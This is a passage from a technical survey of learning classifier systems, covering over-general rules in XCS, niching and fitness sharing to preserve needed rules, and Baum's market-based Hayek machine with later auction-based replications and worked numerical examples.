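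According to *Adapting Rule Representation With Four-Parameter Beta Distribution for Learning Classifier Systems* (2025), the standard system still has no explicit mechanism for removing these over-general rules. The paper's own system uses fuzzy conditions, which can match an input partially, and lets each rule's boundary take a different shape. A rule that extends slightly too far then has less influence near its edge, where it is most likely to be wrong. *Fuzzy-UCS Revisited* (2025) also adapts the form of each rule's condition during learning. Gradual boundaries reduce the harm from an over-general rule but do not necessarily remove the rule.

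Current systems also apply accuracy-based selection to more complicated rules. In *X-KAN* (2025), each rule contains a small neural network that approximates a function in one region of the input space. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* (2026) continues this work and keeps the fitness-weighted average for the output. The threshold still has to balance precision against generality, because raising it permits broader rules but also looser approximations. These networks learn from examples with known answers, so the results don't show whether the same fitness measure would work for a team of policies with a shared reward.

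### Long chains

A single error threshold is hard to choose when rewards shrink with distance. With a final reward of 1,000 and a discount factor of 0.71, the right move is worth about 23 on the twelfth step from the goal and 16 on the thirteenth. Suppose a broad rule is right on the twelfth step but wastes a move on the thirteenth, where its action is worth about 12. If XCS tries the rule equally often in both places, the rule predicts about 17 with an error of about 6. That error is below the threshold, so XCS classes the rule as fully accurate and may choose it on the thirteenth step over the correct rule, which predicts 16.

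Lowering the threshold to 1 would show that this rule is inaccurate, but rules near the goal would then have to predict values as high as 1,000 to within 1. Small random variations there could make every rule look inaccurate. Wilson's power function doesn't remove this tradeoff, because it distinguishes between errors only above the threshold.

Credit also takes many trials to travel back from the goal. Drugowitsch and Barry tried to speed this up with eligibility traces, which keep a fading record of recent states so each new reward can update the whole chain of states at once. The method works well in ordinary Q-learning, but in XCS it also carried the wrong predictions of over-general rules back along the chain, and performance sometimes fell.

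Reusing old data has a similar drawback. *XCS Classifier System with Experience Replay* (2020) describes a version of XCS that stores past experiences and trains on them repeatedly, a technique that had helped neural networks learn to play video games. Replay let XCS learn one-step tasks from far fewer new trials, but it could aggravate the system's existing problems with long chains.

### Predicting reward and causing it

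Accuracy measures how closely a rule's prediction matches its target. In a one-step task the target is a real reward, but in a longer task it is partly XCS's own prediction for the next step. If that prediction were stuck at 500 in a state that never leads to a reward, a rule leading to that state could match its target exactly by predicting 355, the discounted value. The rule would then have an accuracy of 1 even though its prediction of the final reward was wrong.

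XCS can correct this if it finds accurate rules for the next step. In Grefenstette's ten-state example, R4 gained credit from rewards that R6 earned in another state. Under XCS, R6 would have a large error if the system tried it in both states. Two narrower rules could then replace it, one predicting a reward of 1,000 in state E and the other predicting zero in state F. R4's prediction would fall to zero, and XCS would choose R5, which leads to a reward of 300. This is an inference from the update rules, and it holds only if the system's sensors can distinguish E from F.

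A rule that predicts its reward perfectly may still contribute nothing. Suppose one XCS population controls the robot's wheels and another controls a lamp, and both receive a payoff of 100 whenever the robot reaches its charger. The lamp has no effect on the robot's movement. Once the wheels reliably take the robot through the open door, the rules for that situation settle at these values:

| Rule at the open door | Prediction | Accuracy | Gain over the other action |
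|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels: go to the charger | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Wheels: turn away | 0 | 1 | −100 |
| Lamp: switch on | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp: switch off | 100 | 1 | 0 |

If each rule is the only one recommending its action, all four also have a fitness of 1. That suits a system that aims to predict every outcome, since all four predictions are correct, but it doesn't measure how much each rule contributes to the payoff. Removing the lamp's rules wouldn't reduce the robot's payoff, while removing the rule that sends it to the charger could lose the robot all of it.

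The last column shows that XCS has the information to separate these cases, because it keeps a prediction for each action, but its fitness formula never compares those predictions. A designer could compare them, but the comparison would be reliable only if the program tried both actions under the same conditions. Suppose the lamp population tried "switch off" only early in training, when the wheels reached the charger half the time, and then always used "switch on". The predictions would be 50 and 100, and the lamp would appear to add 50 to the payoff, even though the whole difference came from improvements in the wheels.

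## How needed rules die out and how niches preserve them

A classifier system's population has a fixed size, so each new copy of one rule replaces another rule. A rule with too much credit therefore does harm beyond its own bids, because its copies displace rules the system needs. Researchers call it premature convergence when a population fills with near-identical rules before it has found everything the task requires. The accuracy-based fitness of XCS can't prevent this alone, because two rules for different situations may both be perfectly accurate and the system has to keep both.

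### How the last copy disappears

Stage-setting rules are especially at risk of dying out. In the letter sequence a, b, a, c, the memory rule needed to predict "c" posts its message in the same cycle that an output rule predicts the "a" after "b", so both rules need a place on the message list.

Suppose the list holds eight messages and the highest bidders win. Every rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of it, and each correct letter earns 100 for the rules that set the output. The output rule is right the first time it acts, so it loses its bid of 10, gains 100 and rises to 190. The memory rule can't gain yet, because the rule that uses its message has earned nothing. If the genetic algorithm runs now, the output rule is about twice as likely to become a parent as the memory rule.

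Once the population contains eight copies of the output rule, each with a strength of 190, they bid 19 each and take all eight places. They split the 100, so each receives 12.5 and its strength falls towards 125. Each copy then bids 12.5, which is still more than the memory rule's 10. The memory rule's message never reaches the list, so the rule that predicts "c" never matches, and neither rule earns anything. The periodic tax weakens both until the program deletes them.

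A rule can also die out by chance. Suppose a population of 400 contains two kinds of rule with equal strengths, and each breeding step copies one randomly chosen rule over another. The number of each kind rises and falls at random until one kind is gone. A kind with 200 copies has an even chance of surviving, and a kind with a single copy has one chance in 400. Biologists call this genetic drift. Once the last copy is gone, only a lucky mutation or crossover can bring the rule back.

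George Robertson and Rick Riolo (1988), in *A Tale of Two Classifier Systems*, studied convergence in systems that learned to predict letter sequences. They measured how uniform the population became. In one test, they started from 7,999 copies of a single rule. Crossover between identical parents produces identical offspring, so at the start only mutation could supply variety.

Besides changing how the system assigned credit to its rules, Robertson and Riolo made three changes that preserved a memory chain. They capped the number of copies of a rule, reserved space on the message list, and let rules mate only if they had bid together. In the invented example, a cap of four copies would leave four places on the list for other rules, and reserved space would let the memory rule's message through however many copies of the output rule there were. Keeping a memory rule in the population is of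 little use if its messages can't get onto the list. Without the reserved space, average performance in their experiments fell from 88.5 to 67.1 per cent.

### One score for several kinds of knowledge

Systems that breed whole lists of rules can lose knowledge too, even though they never divide credit among individual rules. David Schaffer of Vanderbilt University discovered this while trying to teach LS-1 to sort patterns into several classes, and described the work in the 1985 volume that Grefenstette edited. LS-1 failed repeatedly. Schaffer found that its early populations often contained lists that could recognise a particular class, but later populations often did not.

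LS-1 gave each list a single score. If three classes are equally common, a list that recognises classes A and B gets twice the score of a list that recognises only class C. With offspring in proportion to score, the lists that recognise C fall from half the population to a third after one generation, a fifth after two and a ninth after three. In a population of 90, their expected number drops below one after seven generations, even though no other lists recognise class C.

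Schaffer's new version, LS-2, gave each list a separate score for each class and used each score to select an equal share of the next generation. Lists that did well only on class C then competed with one another for a third of the places. A list that did well on two classes could win places through both scores, so selection still favoured lists that did well on more classes.

The test data came from a study of how people walk. Each 12-bit pattern recorded whether each of six leg muscles was on or off in each of two phases of a step. A clinician had sorted 11 patterns into five kinds of gait. LS-2 learned to separate two of the classes after scoring 2,520 lists. Separating three took almost 30,000, and after 100,000 it still had not learned to separate all five.

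Selecting by class protected useless rule lists. Even the random starting populations contained lists that scored perfectly on one class and zero on the others, because each had an over-general rule that matched every pattern and always named the same class. A perfect score on one class was enough for a list to survive, and the offspring of such lists rarely did well on more than one.

Schaffer then gave two points for each right suggestion and took away one for each wrong one. LS-2 now needed to score only 1,440 lists on the two-class task, 43 per cent fewer than before, but the harder tasks showed no such gain. If all classes are equally common, a list that always gives the same answer averages 0.5 points per pattern with two classes, 0 with three and −0.4 with five. A list whose rules never fire scores 0, and LS-2 soon bred such lists.

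The penalty had another weakness. Schaffer applied it to the score for the class the list had failed to recognise, so a list that always answered "flat-footed" still got a perfect score for that class. Applying the penalty to the class the list had wrongly named would have removed that advantage. Schaffer mentioned this alternative but left it for later work.

The scoring that eventually worked resembled that of the SAT, the American college entrance test, where the penalty for a wrong answer shrinks as the number of choices grows. Schaffer set it so that constant guessing earned half the maximum score, because a list of rules that only guesses still gives the genetic algorithm some active rules to improve.

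| Scoring in LS-2 | Two classes | Three classes | Four classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2,520 | almost 30,000 | – | unsolved after 100,000 |
| Two points for right, minus one for wrong | 1,440 | no advantage | – | – |
| Penalty scaled to the number of classes | – | 6,921 | 26,591 | – |
| The same, with no option to delay once a rule suggests an answer | – | 5,647 | 15,938 | 44,509 |

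Schaffer also tuned the population size and the crossover and mutation rates during the later experiments, and averaged only three runs at each setting, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the new scoring.

Another attempt to protect diversity backfired. In a second paper in the same volume, Schaffer applied separate selection to problems with several goals and added a bonus for unbeaten solutions. A solution was beaten if another did at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. The program took a small penalty from each beaten solution and divided the total among the unbeaten ones.

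Suppose the penalty is one point and the population has 60 members. Each unbeaten member gains one point if 30 are unbeaten, but 29 points if only two are. Early populations sometimes had only one or two unbeaten members. Their offspring took over and the population converged on a poor solution, so Schaffer dropped the bonus.

### Mating and crowding within a niche

LS-2 could protect each class only because a teacher had labelled the patterns. In another paper in the volume edited by Grefenstette, Lashon Booker proposed a way to preserve niches that the system has to discover for itself. A niche is a set of situations in which the same rules apply and compete with one another. Booker identified competing rules by the messages they matched.

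Under restricted mating, the genetic algorithm picks both parents from rules that match the same message. Without this restriction, it might cross 1111####, which suits one category of messages, with 0000####, which suits another. If it cuts them after the second symbol, the offspring are 1100#### and 0011####, and neither matches any message in either category. Similarly, in Schaffer's experiments, two methods that encouraged mating between solutions with different strengths both did worse than random mating.

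Booker's crowding method limits the size of each niche. Whenever a message arrives, each matching rule pays a tenth of its strength as tax, and all the matching rules share a fixed rebate. In Booker's tests the rebate was 1,600, so a rule's strength settles where its share of 1,600 equals a tenth of that strength:

| Rules that match the message | Rebate for each | Settled strength |
|---|---|---|
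| 25 | 64 | 640 |
| 50 | 32 | 320 |
| 100 | 16 | 160 |

The program deletes rules with a probability inversely proportional to their strength. A rule in a niche of 100 is therefore four times as likely to be deleted as one in a niche of 25. The larger niche also has four times as many rules, so the next deletion is 16 times as likely to happen there. The periodic taxes described earlier do not depend on how many similar rules exist.

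Booker tested both methods together on a population of 200 conditions. One task had two categories, strings beginning with eight 1s and strings beginning with eight 0s, and another had three. In each case the population divided into groups that specialised in different categories. The average distance from an ideal population ranged from 7.9 to 11.6, compared with 5.0 to 7.8 when a simpler system had only one category to learn.

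That comparison is indirect because it doesn't show how the same tasks would have gone without the two methods. The experiment also scored rule conditions only by how well they matched messages, with no actions or payoffs. It supports niching as a way to cover several categories, but it didn't test whether niching can preserve a chain of rules.

Losing variety also leaves a population unprepared for change. In Booker's example, a system adapts to messages that begin with 11010, and then the first two symbols stop mattering. Most of its rules specify those symbols, so many new messages match no rule. Booker therefore ranked rules that nearly matched by how many symbols failed to match, so that the genetic algorithm still had rules to work with. This reduced the final distance to the ideal from 36.6 to 7.3 for a category defined only by its first symbol, when the starting conditions had few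 don't-care symbols.

Later systems made breeding within niches part of their basic design. In *Classifier Fitness Based on Accuracy*, the 1995 paper on XCS, Wilson ran the genetic algorithm only among rules that matched the current situation. He narrowed this in 1998 to rules that also recommended the chosen action. The reason, as Bull (2014) explains in *Exploiting generalisation symmetries in accuracy-based learning classifier systems*, is that two actions may require different generalisations, and crossing rules for both can again produce conditions that suit neither.

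XCS also controls how often each niche breeds. It records when each rule last took part in breeding and runs the genetic algorithm only if enough time has passed since then, on average, for the rules in the current set. This makes it harder for the most frequently visited situations to use up all the breeding, as the squares near the food did in Cliff and Ross's corridor. XCS also tends to delete rules from large niches, which pushes niches towards equal size.

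### Sharing the reward

Fitness sharing controls niche size by dividing each niche's reward among its members, so each rule receives less as the niche becomes more crowded. Suppose a population has 110 rules and two niches, with rewards of 1,000 and 100, and each rule is useful in only one niche.

Without sharing, rules in the first niche have ten times as many offspring as rules in the second. An even split of 55 and 55 becomes 100 and 10 after one generation and about 109 and 1 after two, and after three generations the expected number in the second niche is 0.11. With sharing, the population also moves towards 100 and 10, but it stays there, because every rule then receives 10:

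| Rules in the two niches | Reward per rule in the 1,000 niche | Reward per rule in the 100 niche |
|---|---|---|
| 55 and 55 | 18.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 and 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 109 and 1 | 9.2 | 100 |

When only one rule is left in the second niche, it earns almost 11 times as much as any rule in the first. The niche can therefore recover as long as it keeps at least one member.

Chance can still eliminate the second niche. A niche's total reward is the same however many rules share it, so each rule in the next generation has a one in 11 chance of coming from the second niche. The chance that all 110 come from the first is about one in 36,000. In a population of 22, where the second niche gets only two places on average, the chance of losing it rises to about one in eight per generation. If the second niche's reward were 10 instead of 100, even a population of 110 would have about a one in three chance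 of losing it each generation. XCS's bias toward equal-sized niches would avoid this, because each niche would have about 55 rules whatever its reward.

Horn, Goldberg and Deb (1994), in *Implicit niching in a learning classifier system*, studied in isolation how a classifier system keeps a diverse set of rules that together solve a problem. Bull and Hurst, in *ZCS Redux*, describe the 1994 analysis as a Markov chain model, in which the probability of each possible next population depends only on the current one. Researchers can use such a model to calculate how long a niche will last.

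A program can also share fitness without dividing any reward. Forrest, Perelson and Smith (1992) used a simplified immune system to analyse genetic algorithms that look for a cooperative population instead of one best member. The immune system needs antibodies that together recognise many antigens, the molecules that mark invaders.

Forrest, Javornik and colleagues tested the idea with 64-bit strings in *Using Genetic Algorithms to Explore Pattern Recognition in the Immune System* (1993). An antibody's match score is the number of bits in which it differs from an antigen, because the two must be complementary. The program picks an antigen, draws a random sample of antibodies, and credits only the best match in the sample. It repeats this with many antigens before breeding. Antibodies for the same antigen compete for the same wins, so each wins less often as their number grows.

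With two equally common antigens, a population that started with 99 per cent of one antibody and 1 per cent of the other reached an even split in fewer than ten generations. When three antigens made up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of encounters, the antibodies settled into the same proportions. The method could even keep separate groups of antibodies for two antigens that differed by a single bit.

Larger populations could hold more groups. A population of 50 could hold antibodies for three antigens, a population of 100 for five, and a population of 200 for 11. All 50 runs failed when Forrest and colleagues added one more antigen in any of these cases. They estimated that a group needed about 15 copies to last. Many of those copies are redundant, in that removing one changes nothing, but a group with far fewer tends to die out.

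Sample size, the setting that preserves diversity, also influences how broad the surviving rules are. In one antibody experiment, each of three specialists matched all 66 bits of one antigen and 22 bits of each of the others, for an average of about 37, while a generalist matched 44 bits of all three. With samples of two or three antibodies, only the generalist survived, because the right specialist was often missing from the sample. With samples of six, both kinds survived, and with seven or more, the specialists took over.

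### Can sharing replace accuracy?

Bull and Hurst argue that the reward sharing in ZCS can protect it from strong over-general rules without any measure of accuracy. They modelled a task with two inputs and two actions:

| Input | Payoff for action 0 | Payoff for action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 8 | 1,000 |

The rule "always 0" earns 3,000 on input 0 and 8 on input 1. Its average of 1,504 is more than the 1,000 that the right rule for input 1 can earn. Without sharing, the model population filled with copies of a single rule, "for input 0, action 0". With sharing, four kinds of rule survived with equal fitness, and "always 0" died out. When many rules share the 3,000, each receives no more than rules in other niches do, so "always 0" earns an ordinary share on input 0 and at most 8 on input 1.

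Bull and Hurst call the result optimal on average, because the best action has the most rules supporting it. But ZCS chooses actions at random, with probability proportional to the total strength of the rules for each action. For input 0, the settled population gives action 0 about three times the total strength of action 1, so the system would choose the worse action about a quarter of the time. It would average 2,500 on that input, out of a possible 3,000. Sharing also preserves rules for the less profitable action, so the system needs some other way to ignore them when it acts.

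Protection also depends on how fast strengths change. Bull and Hurst raised the payoff from 8 to 800, which makes "always 0" much harder to remove. When each update moved strengths a fifth of the way towards the latest payoff, the model still settled on the right rules, even if it started almost entirely with broad ones. With updates of four-fifths, "always 0" remained more common than any correct rule for input 1. In a two-step task, however, both rates worked, and the faster one produced more copies of a simple rule that solved both steps.

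Bull and Hurst then tried ZCS itself on two grid worlds that earlier researchers had used. One was a small field of trees, and the other was the winding corridor of 18 squares where Cliff and Ross had seen ZCS fail. They used a faster learning rate in both worlds, changed one other setting for the field of trees, and doubled the population to 800 for the corridor. They averaged the results over ten runs.

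| World | Best possible average steps | While still breeding and choosing by lottery | With breeding off and the strongest action always chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 1.7 | about 1.9 | optimal |
| Corridor | 9.5 | about 20 | optimal |

With Wilson's original settings, ZCS took about three steps in the field while it was still breeding rules and 2.3 when it always chose the strongest action. Better settings also helped a version of ZCS that had one bit of memory. In a maze with two squares that looked alike, it averaged close to the best possible 2.9 steps, compared with 3.5 under the original settings.

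Bull and Hurst concluded that ZCS had failed in Cliff and Ross's corridor because unsuitable settings disrupted the sharing. They doubted that over-general rules were the cause, and when they started ZCS with far more don't-care symbols, performance changed little. This is reasonable evidence that over-general rules need not ruin the system. It doesn't fully explain the earlier collapses, because an average of ten runs can hide a collapse in one of them, and because the doubled population also left more room for the rules for distant squares.

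That extra room matters for early rules, which act far from the reward. Wilson had objected that discounting makes these rules look less fit, so fitness sharing would lose them. Bull and Hurst replied that sharing gives every surviving rule about the same fitness, with fewer rules in the less profitable niches. Their measurements in the corridor showed this pattern.

But a population can't contain a fraction of a rule. If the number of rules for each square were proportional to its discounted payoff, with a discount factor of 0.71 per step, a population of 400 would have about 116 rules for the square next to the food, five for the tenth square and a third of a rule for the eighteenth. With 800 rules, the eighteenth square would still average only two-thirds of a rule, so the system would sometimes lose its last rule there and have to create a new one.

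XCS, which bases fitness on accuracy, has trouble with the same corridor. According to Bull and Hurst, Lanzi found that XCS took about 250 steps to reach the food until he added the Specify operator. Barry found that XCS tends to lose early stage-setting rules in long tasks, where discounting shrinks the differences between payoffs. Bull and Hurst objected that Kovacs's comparison of strength with accuracy had left out fitness sharing. Their results show that a strength-based system can work in these worlds, but they had to choose different settings for each world and left open how hard choosing them would be in general.

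They also changed the payoffs after the model had settled. When they swapped the payoffs of two common rules, the population adapted in about 500 breeding steps. When they moved the payoff of 3,000 to a rule that previously had a payoff of 8, adapting took about 5,000 steps, because the population contained so little of that rule. The model allows fractions of a rule, so a rare rule never vanishes completely. A real system might have lost the last copy and would then have had to wait for a mutation to recreate it.

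### What niching costs

Niching takes up space that a system could use for a wider search. If each niche needs about 15 copies to last, as in the immune-system experiments, a population of 400 has room for fewer than 30 niches. Too much protection also weakens selection. Vargas, Takano and Murata (2013), in *Self Organizing Classifiers and Niched Fitness*, attribute some of the remaining problems with generalisation to the difficulty of balancing fitness pressure against niche pressure.

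A niche does not guarantee that its members are useful, either. Schaffer's lists that always named one class survived because each had a niche to itself. A rule that contributes nothing but always acts beside a useful one also keeps its share of the niche's reward.

Breeding within niches can also stop the system from reusing what it has learned. In the multiplexer, XCS needs each condition twice, once with the right action and once with the wrong one. If it breeds only rules with the same action, a good condition found for one action can reach the other only when a mutation changes the action. Otherwise the genetic algorithm has to find the condition again.

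Bull tested a remedy in a simplified version of XCS. Each rule had one condition but kept a separate prediction and error for every action. On the 20-bit multiplexer, 1,000 of these rules reached perfect performance after about 60,000 trials. Ordinary rules did not do so reliably with a population of 1,000 and needed 2,000 to match it.

The advantage depends on how much the actions have in common. Bull made the reward for a wrong answer depend on an extra bit, so one condition could no longer predict both rewards exactly. A population of 1,000 multi-action rules then failed, and with 2,000 rules the two designs did about equally well. On a larger, 37-bit version of the problem, the multi-action rules learned significantly faster. They also handled training data in which four-fifths of the examples had the same answer, while ordinary rules did not. Since every multi-action rule stored information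 about both answers, information about the rare answer was less likely to disappear from the population.

It is less clear that rules need to mate within their niche. Wilson suggested in 1994 that breeding across the whole population could run alongside breeding within niches, to offset inbreeding. Bull describes a later experiment by Kovacs and Tindale on the 11-bit multiplexer that separated niching's effect on how often a rule breeds from its restriction on mates. Ordinary breeding across the whole population did worst. Letting rules breed as often as they would under niching, but with any other rule, may have done slightly better than full niching. If so, most of the benefit on this task came from giving rules in different niches a fair chance to breed. The 11-bit multiplexer has no overlapping niches, though, so the result may not carry over to tasks where one rule serves several niches.

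## Making rules buy and sell the right to act

Niching changes which rules breed but not the payments between rules. Eric Baum, a computer scientist at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, argued in the 1990s that these payments were the main reason classifier systems failed. He thought Holland's economy was badly designed because a rule could earn money while making the whole system worse. In Baum's alternative, one rule at a time buys the right to act, and it can recover the price only from the payoff or from the next buyer.

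### Ownership and conservation of money

In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) argue that classifier systems misassign credit because no rule has a clear claim to the payoff. Any rule can profit just by being active when the payoff arrives, as the idle rule at the robot's open door did. They compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by adding animals to a shared pasture until the animals ruin it.

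Baum's first principle is that everything has an owner, who can refuse to sell. At any moment, one agent (Baum's word for a rule or module) owns the whole world, meaning only it may act and collect the payoff. This removes both free-riding rules in the robot example, because neither can be active at the same time as a useful rule.

The second principle is that money is conserved, so whatever one agent pays, another receives. A classifier system breaks it if it assigns half of each bid to a detector message, because that half disappears. A system can also create money, for instance by giving every new rule a starting balance. Rules can then survive on that money without helping to earn any.

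If both principles hold and every agent accepts only profitable trades, a new agent can earn money only by increasing what the world pays the system as a whole. An abstract reproduced in *Manifesto for an Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence* (2007), the Emergent Epistemology Salon's discussion notes on a 1998 paper by Baum, compares this result to the First Theorem of Welfare Economics. That theorem says that in an ideal competitive market, no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

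The condition about profitable trades is hard to meet because the agents start as random programs. Baum expected agents that overpaid to go broke. Natural ecosystems lack this protection because animals can take what others have. Miller and Drexler (1988) had already compared ecosystems and markets as models for evolving capable software in *Comparative Ecology*.

### One round of the Hayek machine

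Baum called the system the Hayek machine. In the version from 2000, each agent is a small computer program with a store of money, its wealth. A round has six steps:

1. Each agent simulates its program on the current state of the world and calculates a number, which serves as its estimate of the value of the state it would reach. It bids that number or its whole wealth, whichever is smaller.
2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner. The first winner in a run has no seller to pay, so its money leaves the system.
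3. The winner carries out its actions.
4. The winner receives any payoff and, if the run continues, the next winning bid.
5. After the run, every agent pays a tiny tax for the computation it used. The program removes agents whose wealth has fallen below their starting capital and returns what is left to their creators.
6. Any agent with more than ten times the starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself. It pays the copy's starting capital and later receives about a tenth of the copy's profits.

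Agent creation happens during the auctions, but the order makes little difference here. An owner that doesn't want to sell can outbid everyone else at no cost, because it pays itself.

The example of the robot and its charger shows how the money moves. The payoff is 100, and three agents start with 100 each. The opener opens the door, the driver takes the robot through it, and the lamp agent, which is new to the example, only switches on a lamp. When the door is closed, the opener bids 60, and the lamp agent bids 70 if the lamp is off. When the door is open, the driver bids 90. The table leaves out the tax and the creators' shares.

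| Event | Opener | Driver | Lamp agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lamp agent pays 70 and switches on the lamp | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| Opener pays the lamp agent 60 and opens the door | 40 | 100 | 90 |
| Driver pays the opener 90 and reaches the charger | 130 | 10 | 90 |
| Driver receives the payoff of 100 | 130 | 110 | 90 |

The lamp agent bought a closed door for 70 and sold it, still closed, for 60. Its wealth is now below its starting capital of 100, so the program removes it. If it had bid less than 60, it would never have acted, and the tax would still have taken its wealth below 100. The opener makes a profit of 30 whether or not the lamp agent takes part. Under the bucket brigade, by contrast, an idle rule beside the opener would halve the opener's income.

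Competition then raises the prices. If a copy of the opener bids 80 for the closed door, it outbids its parent and still makes 10 when it sells the open door. Similar competition pushes the price of the open door towards 100. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), Baum describes the intended effects: the price comes to estimate future reward, the auction picks the agent with the highest estimate, and new agents can enter only if they do better than their direct competitors.

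The machine also separates an agent's bids from its wealth, which Holland's strength combines. A tax on wealth reduces an agent's savings without lowering its bids, unless the agent is nearly broke, whereas a tax on strength lowers a rule's bids. The machine's population has no fixed size, so copying one agent doesn't automatically displace another.

### Stacks of 200 blocks

Baum and Durdanovic tested the machine mainly on Blocks World, a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. One stack is a template, and the machine has to copy it by moving blocks one at a time among the other three, then signal that it has finished. A perfect copy earns a reward equal to the template's height, and anything else earns nothing. With 200 blocks and three colours, the machine can make about 3,170 grabs and drops before time runs out.

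The best run solved almost 90 per cent of these 200-block puzzles. Hundreds of agents acted in sequence on each one, even though the only reward came at the end. The population had settled into three kinds of agent. A few removed wrong blocks, about a thousand tried different ways of adding right ones, and others declared the puzzle finished.

This result depended on help from the programmers. They supplied a function called NumCorrect, which counts how many blocks at the bottom of the new stack match the template. They also started with one-block puzzles and increased the size as the system improved.

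| Method | NumCorrect supplied? | Template height |
|---|---|---|
| Hayek machine | Yes | 200, almost 90% solved |
| Hayek machine | No | About 50 |
| Hayek machine with a random-choice instruction | No | 20, after a week of training |
| Neural network | Yes | 8 |
| Neural network | No | 4 |
| Genetic programming | In some runs | 3, 70% solved; 4, 30% solved |

The random-choice instruction helped the machine rediscover NumCorrect exactly, but its version took far more computation than the supplied one.

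Baum and Durdanovic ran the competing methods themselves. The neural network had an easier task because the program signaled when the copy was complete, but its input covered only the top five blocks of each stack. Genetic programming, which evolves whole programs by mutation and crossover, is a fairer comparison because it used the same programming language as the agents. Its much lower scores suggest that dividing the work among separately paid agents helped. A planning program that did not learn, but was given the goal, had already solved a simpler 100-block puzzle in 11 minutes.

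The machine learned to place about ten of a Rubik's cube's 20 corner and edge pieces when it was rewarded for each further piece it placed in a fixed order. In every version of the task, progress stopped after a few days because the next improvement needed a longer piece of code than mutation was likely to find.

Baum and Durdanovic also deliberately broke their own principles. When they chose the winner by a lottery weighted by bids, as Wilson's ZCS does, the system never solved more than six blocks, even with NumCorrect. When money entered from outside, the agents evolved to collect it and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. When the tax was too high, the population became essentially random. The outside-money and high-tax results support Baum's diagnosis. The lottery result is harder to interpret, because a lottery among a thousand similar bids often picks a bad agent, which could ruin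 a long sequence even if every price were right.

Selling the right to act limits which sets of rules can survive. An agent goes broke unless later agents, on average, bid more than it did. A programmer might give an exception a high bid so that it acts before a default rule, but if the bids that follow are usually lower, the exception loses money. Baum's first Hayek machine had this problem and solved large puzzles only with extra rewards for partial progress.

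### A second team's results

In 2001, Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber rebuilt a later version of the machine in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*. Baum and Durdanovic had reported that this version could solve Blocks World at any height, but the rebuilt version typically reached a height of five and then stopped improving. When the researchers installed the five agents of the known general solution by hand, the system reached a height of 30 within 1,000 puzzles. Letting those agents create copies then slowed progress considerably, probably because new copies kept winning auctions and disrupting the solution.

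They had changed several details, including the reward, so this wasn't an exact replication. But they found the machine hard to reproduce and called stabilizing it an art, whereas Baum and Durdanovic had reported that their results were largely insensitive to the settings.

Kwee and colleagues also gave the machine one bit of memory and tested it on a small maze with two look-alike squares, adapted from Cliff and Ross's. After about 1,000 attempts, the machine had learned to set the bit before reaching them. Only eight agents remained from a population that had reached a thousand or more, and all their bids had settled at 100, the reward for reaching the food.

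In the Hayek machine, the agents that set the memory bit were stage-setting agents, and they sold the world for the same price as the agents that moved did. Setting the bit is an action like any other, so the agent that does it owns the world and can sell it. In Holland's system, a memory rule earns income only when another rule uses its message.

The solution also contained wasted steps. From one starting position, the machine set the bit to 1, moved north and set it back to 0, although a more general rule for moving north would have made both changes unnecessary. Every price was 100, so the agents that took these steps broke even. Only the small tax puts pressure on an agent that adds nothing and buys and sells at the same price.

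### Second-price auctions

In the Hayek machine, winners pay what they bid, which gives each agent a reason to bid less than the right to act is worth. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) used a second-price auction instead, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the right to act is worth 0.8 to an agent. If the best rival bid is 0.7, every bid above 0.7 wins at the same price, so bidding less than 0.8 saves nothing and may lose the auction. If the best rival bid is 0.9, winning means paying 0.9 for something worth 0.8. The agent's best bid is 0.8 in both cases.

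In a longer task, the right to act is worth the immediate reward plus the discounted price at the next auction. Chang and colleagues prove that if every agent bids the total reward that would follow from its action if all later choices were the best ones, none can gain by changing its own bid. In this Nash equilibrium, the highest bidder's action is always the best one. The proof assumes that agents see the full state and act one at a time. It doesn't show that agents will learn these bids, and the system can have other, worse equilibria.

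A second-price auction can also create money. If the buyer bids 0.9 and the second-highest bid is 0.5, the buyer pays 0.5, but the seller receives 0.9 under the payment rule used in the proof. The buyer could raise its bid further without paying more, inflating the value of every step that leads to it. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. They solve it by having at least two agents for each action. These agents value the right to act equally, so at the intended equilibrium the two highest bids match and the buyer pays what the seller receives.

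They tested this with small neural networks that learned how much to bid, while each agent's action stayed fixed. The results are therefore evidence about how agents learn to bid when they don't also have to learn how to act. In one task, the system had to move right along a chain of states to earn a reward of 0.8 within 20 steps.

| Payment rule | Seller receives | Buyer pays | Bids with one agent per action | Bids with two agents per action |
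|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | Highest bid | Highest bid | Near zero | Pass the reward back, but less accurately |
| Ordinary second-price | Highest bid | Second-highest bid | Inflated for moving left | Inflated for moving left |
| Money-conserving second-price | Second-highest bid | Second-highest bid | Near zero | Closest to the true values |

None of the versions with one agent per action found the best route. The money-conserving rule with two agents per action learned fastest. These results support Baum's emphasis on conserving money, but they also show that conservation isn't enough without competition.

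Chang and colleagues also used auctions to choose among pre-trained skills for reaching coloured goals in a two-room grid. When they switched which goal earned the reward, the auction system adapted faster than a single network choosing among the same skills. They averaged these results over only three runs.

### Paying for a dead end

Baum's principles alone don't remove the failure in Westerdale's counterexample, where a rule is paid for a path that never leads to reward. In Grefenstette's ten-state example, R6 earns 1,000 from state E and nothing from state F, while the better path from state B goes through R5 and R7 and earns 300. The following result is calculated from the payment rules, not measured in an experiment.

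Suppose R6 bids 450 in both states, and half of all episodes reach each state. Over two episodes, R6 pays 900 and receives 1,000. It stays solvent because its profit in state E covers its losses in state F. R4 can sell state F to R6 for 450, whereas R5 can sell its state for at most 300. R4 therefore outbids R5, and the system averages 500 per episode instead of the possible 650. This happens even though every state has an owner and no money appears or disappears.

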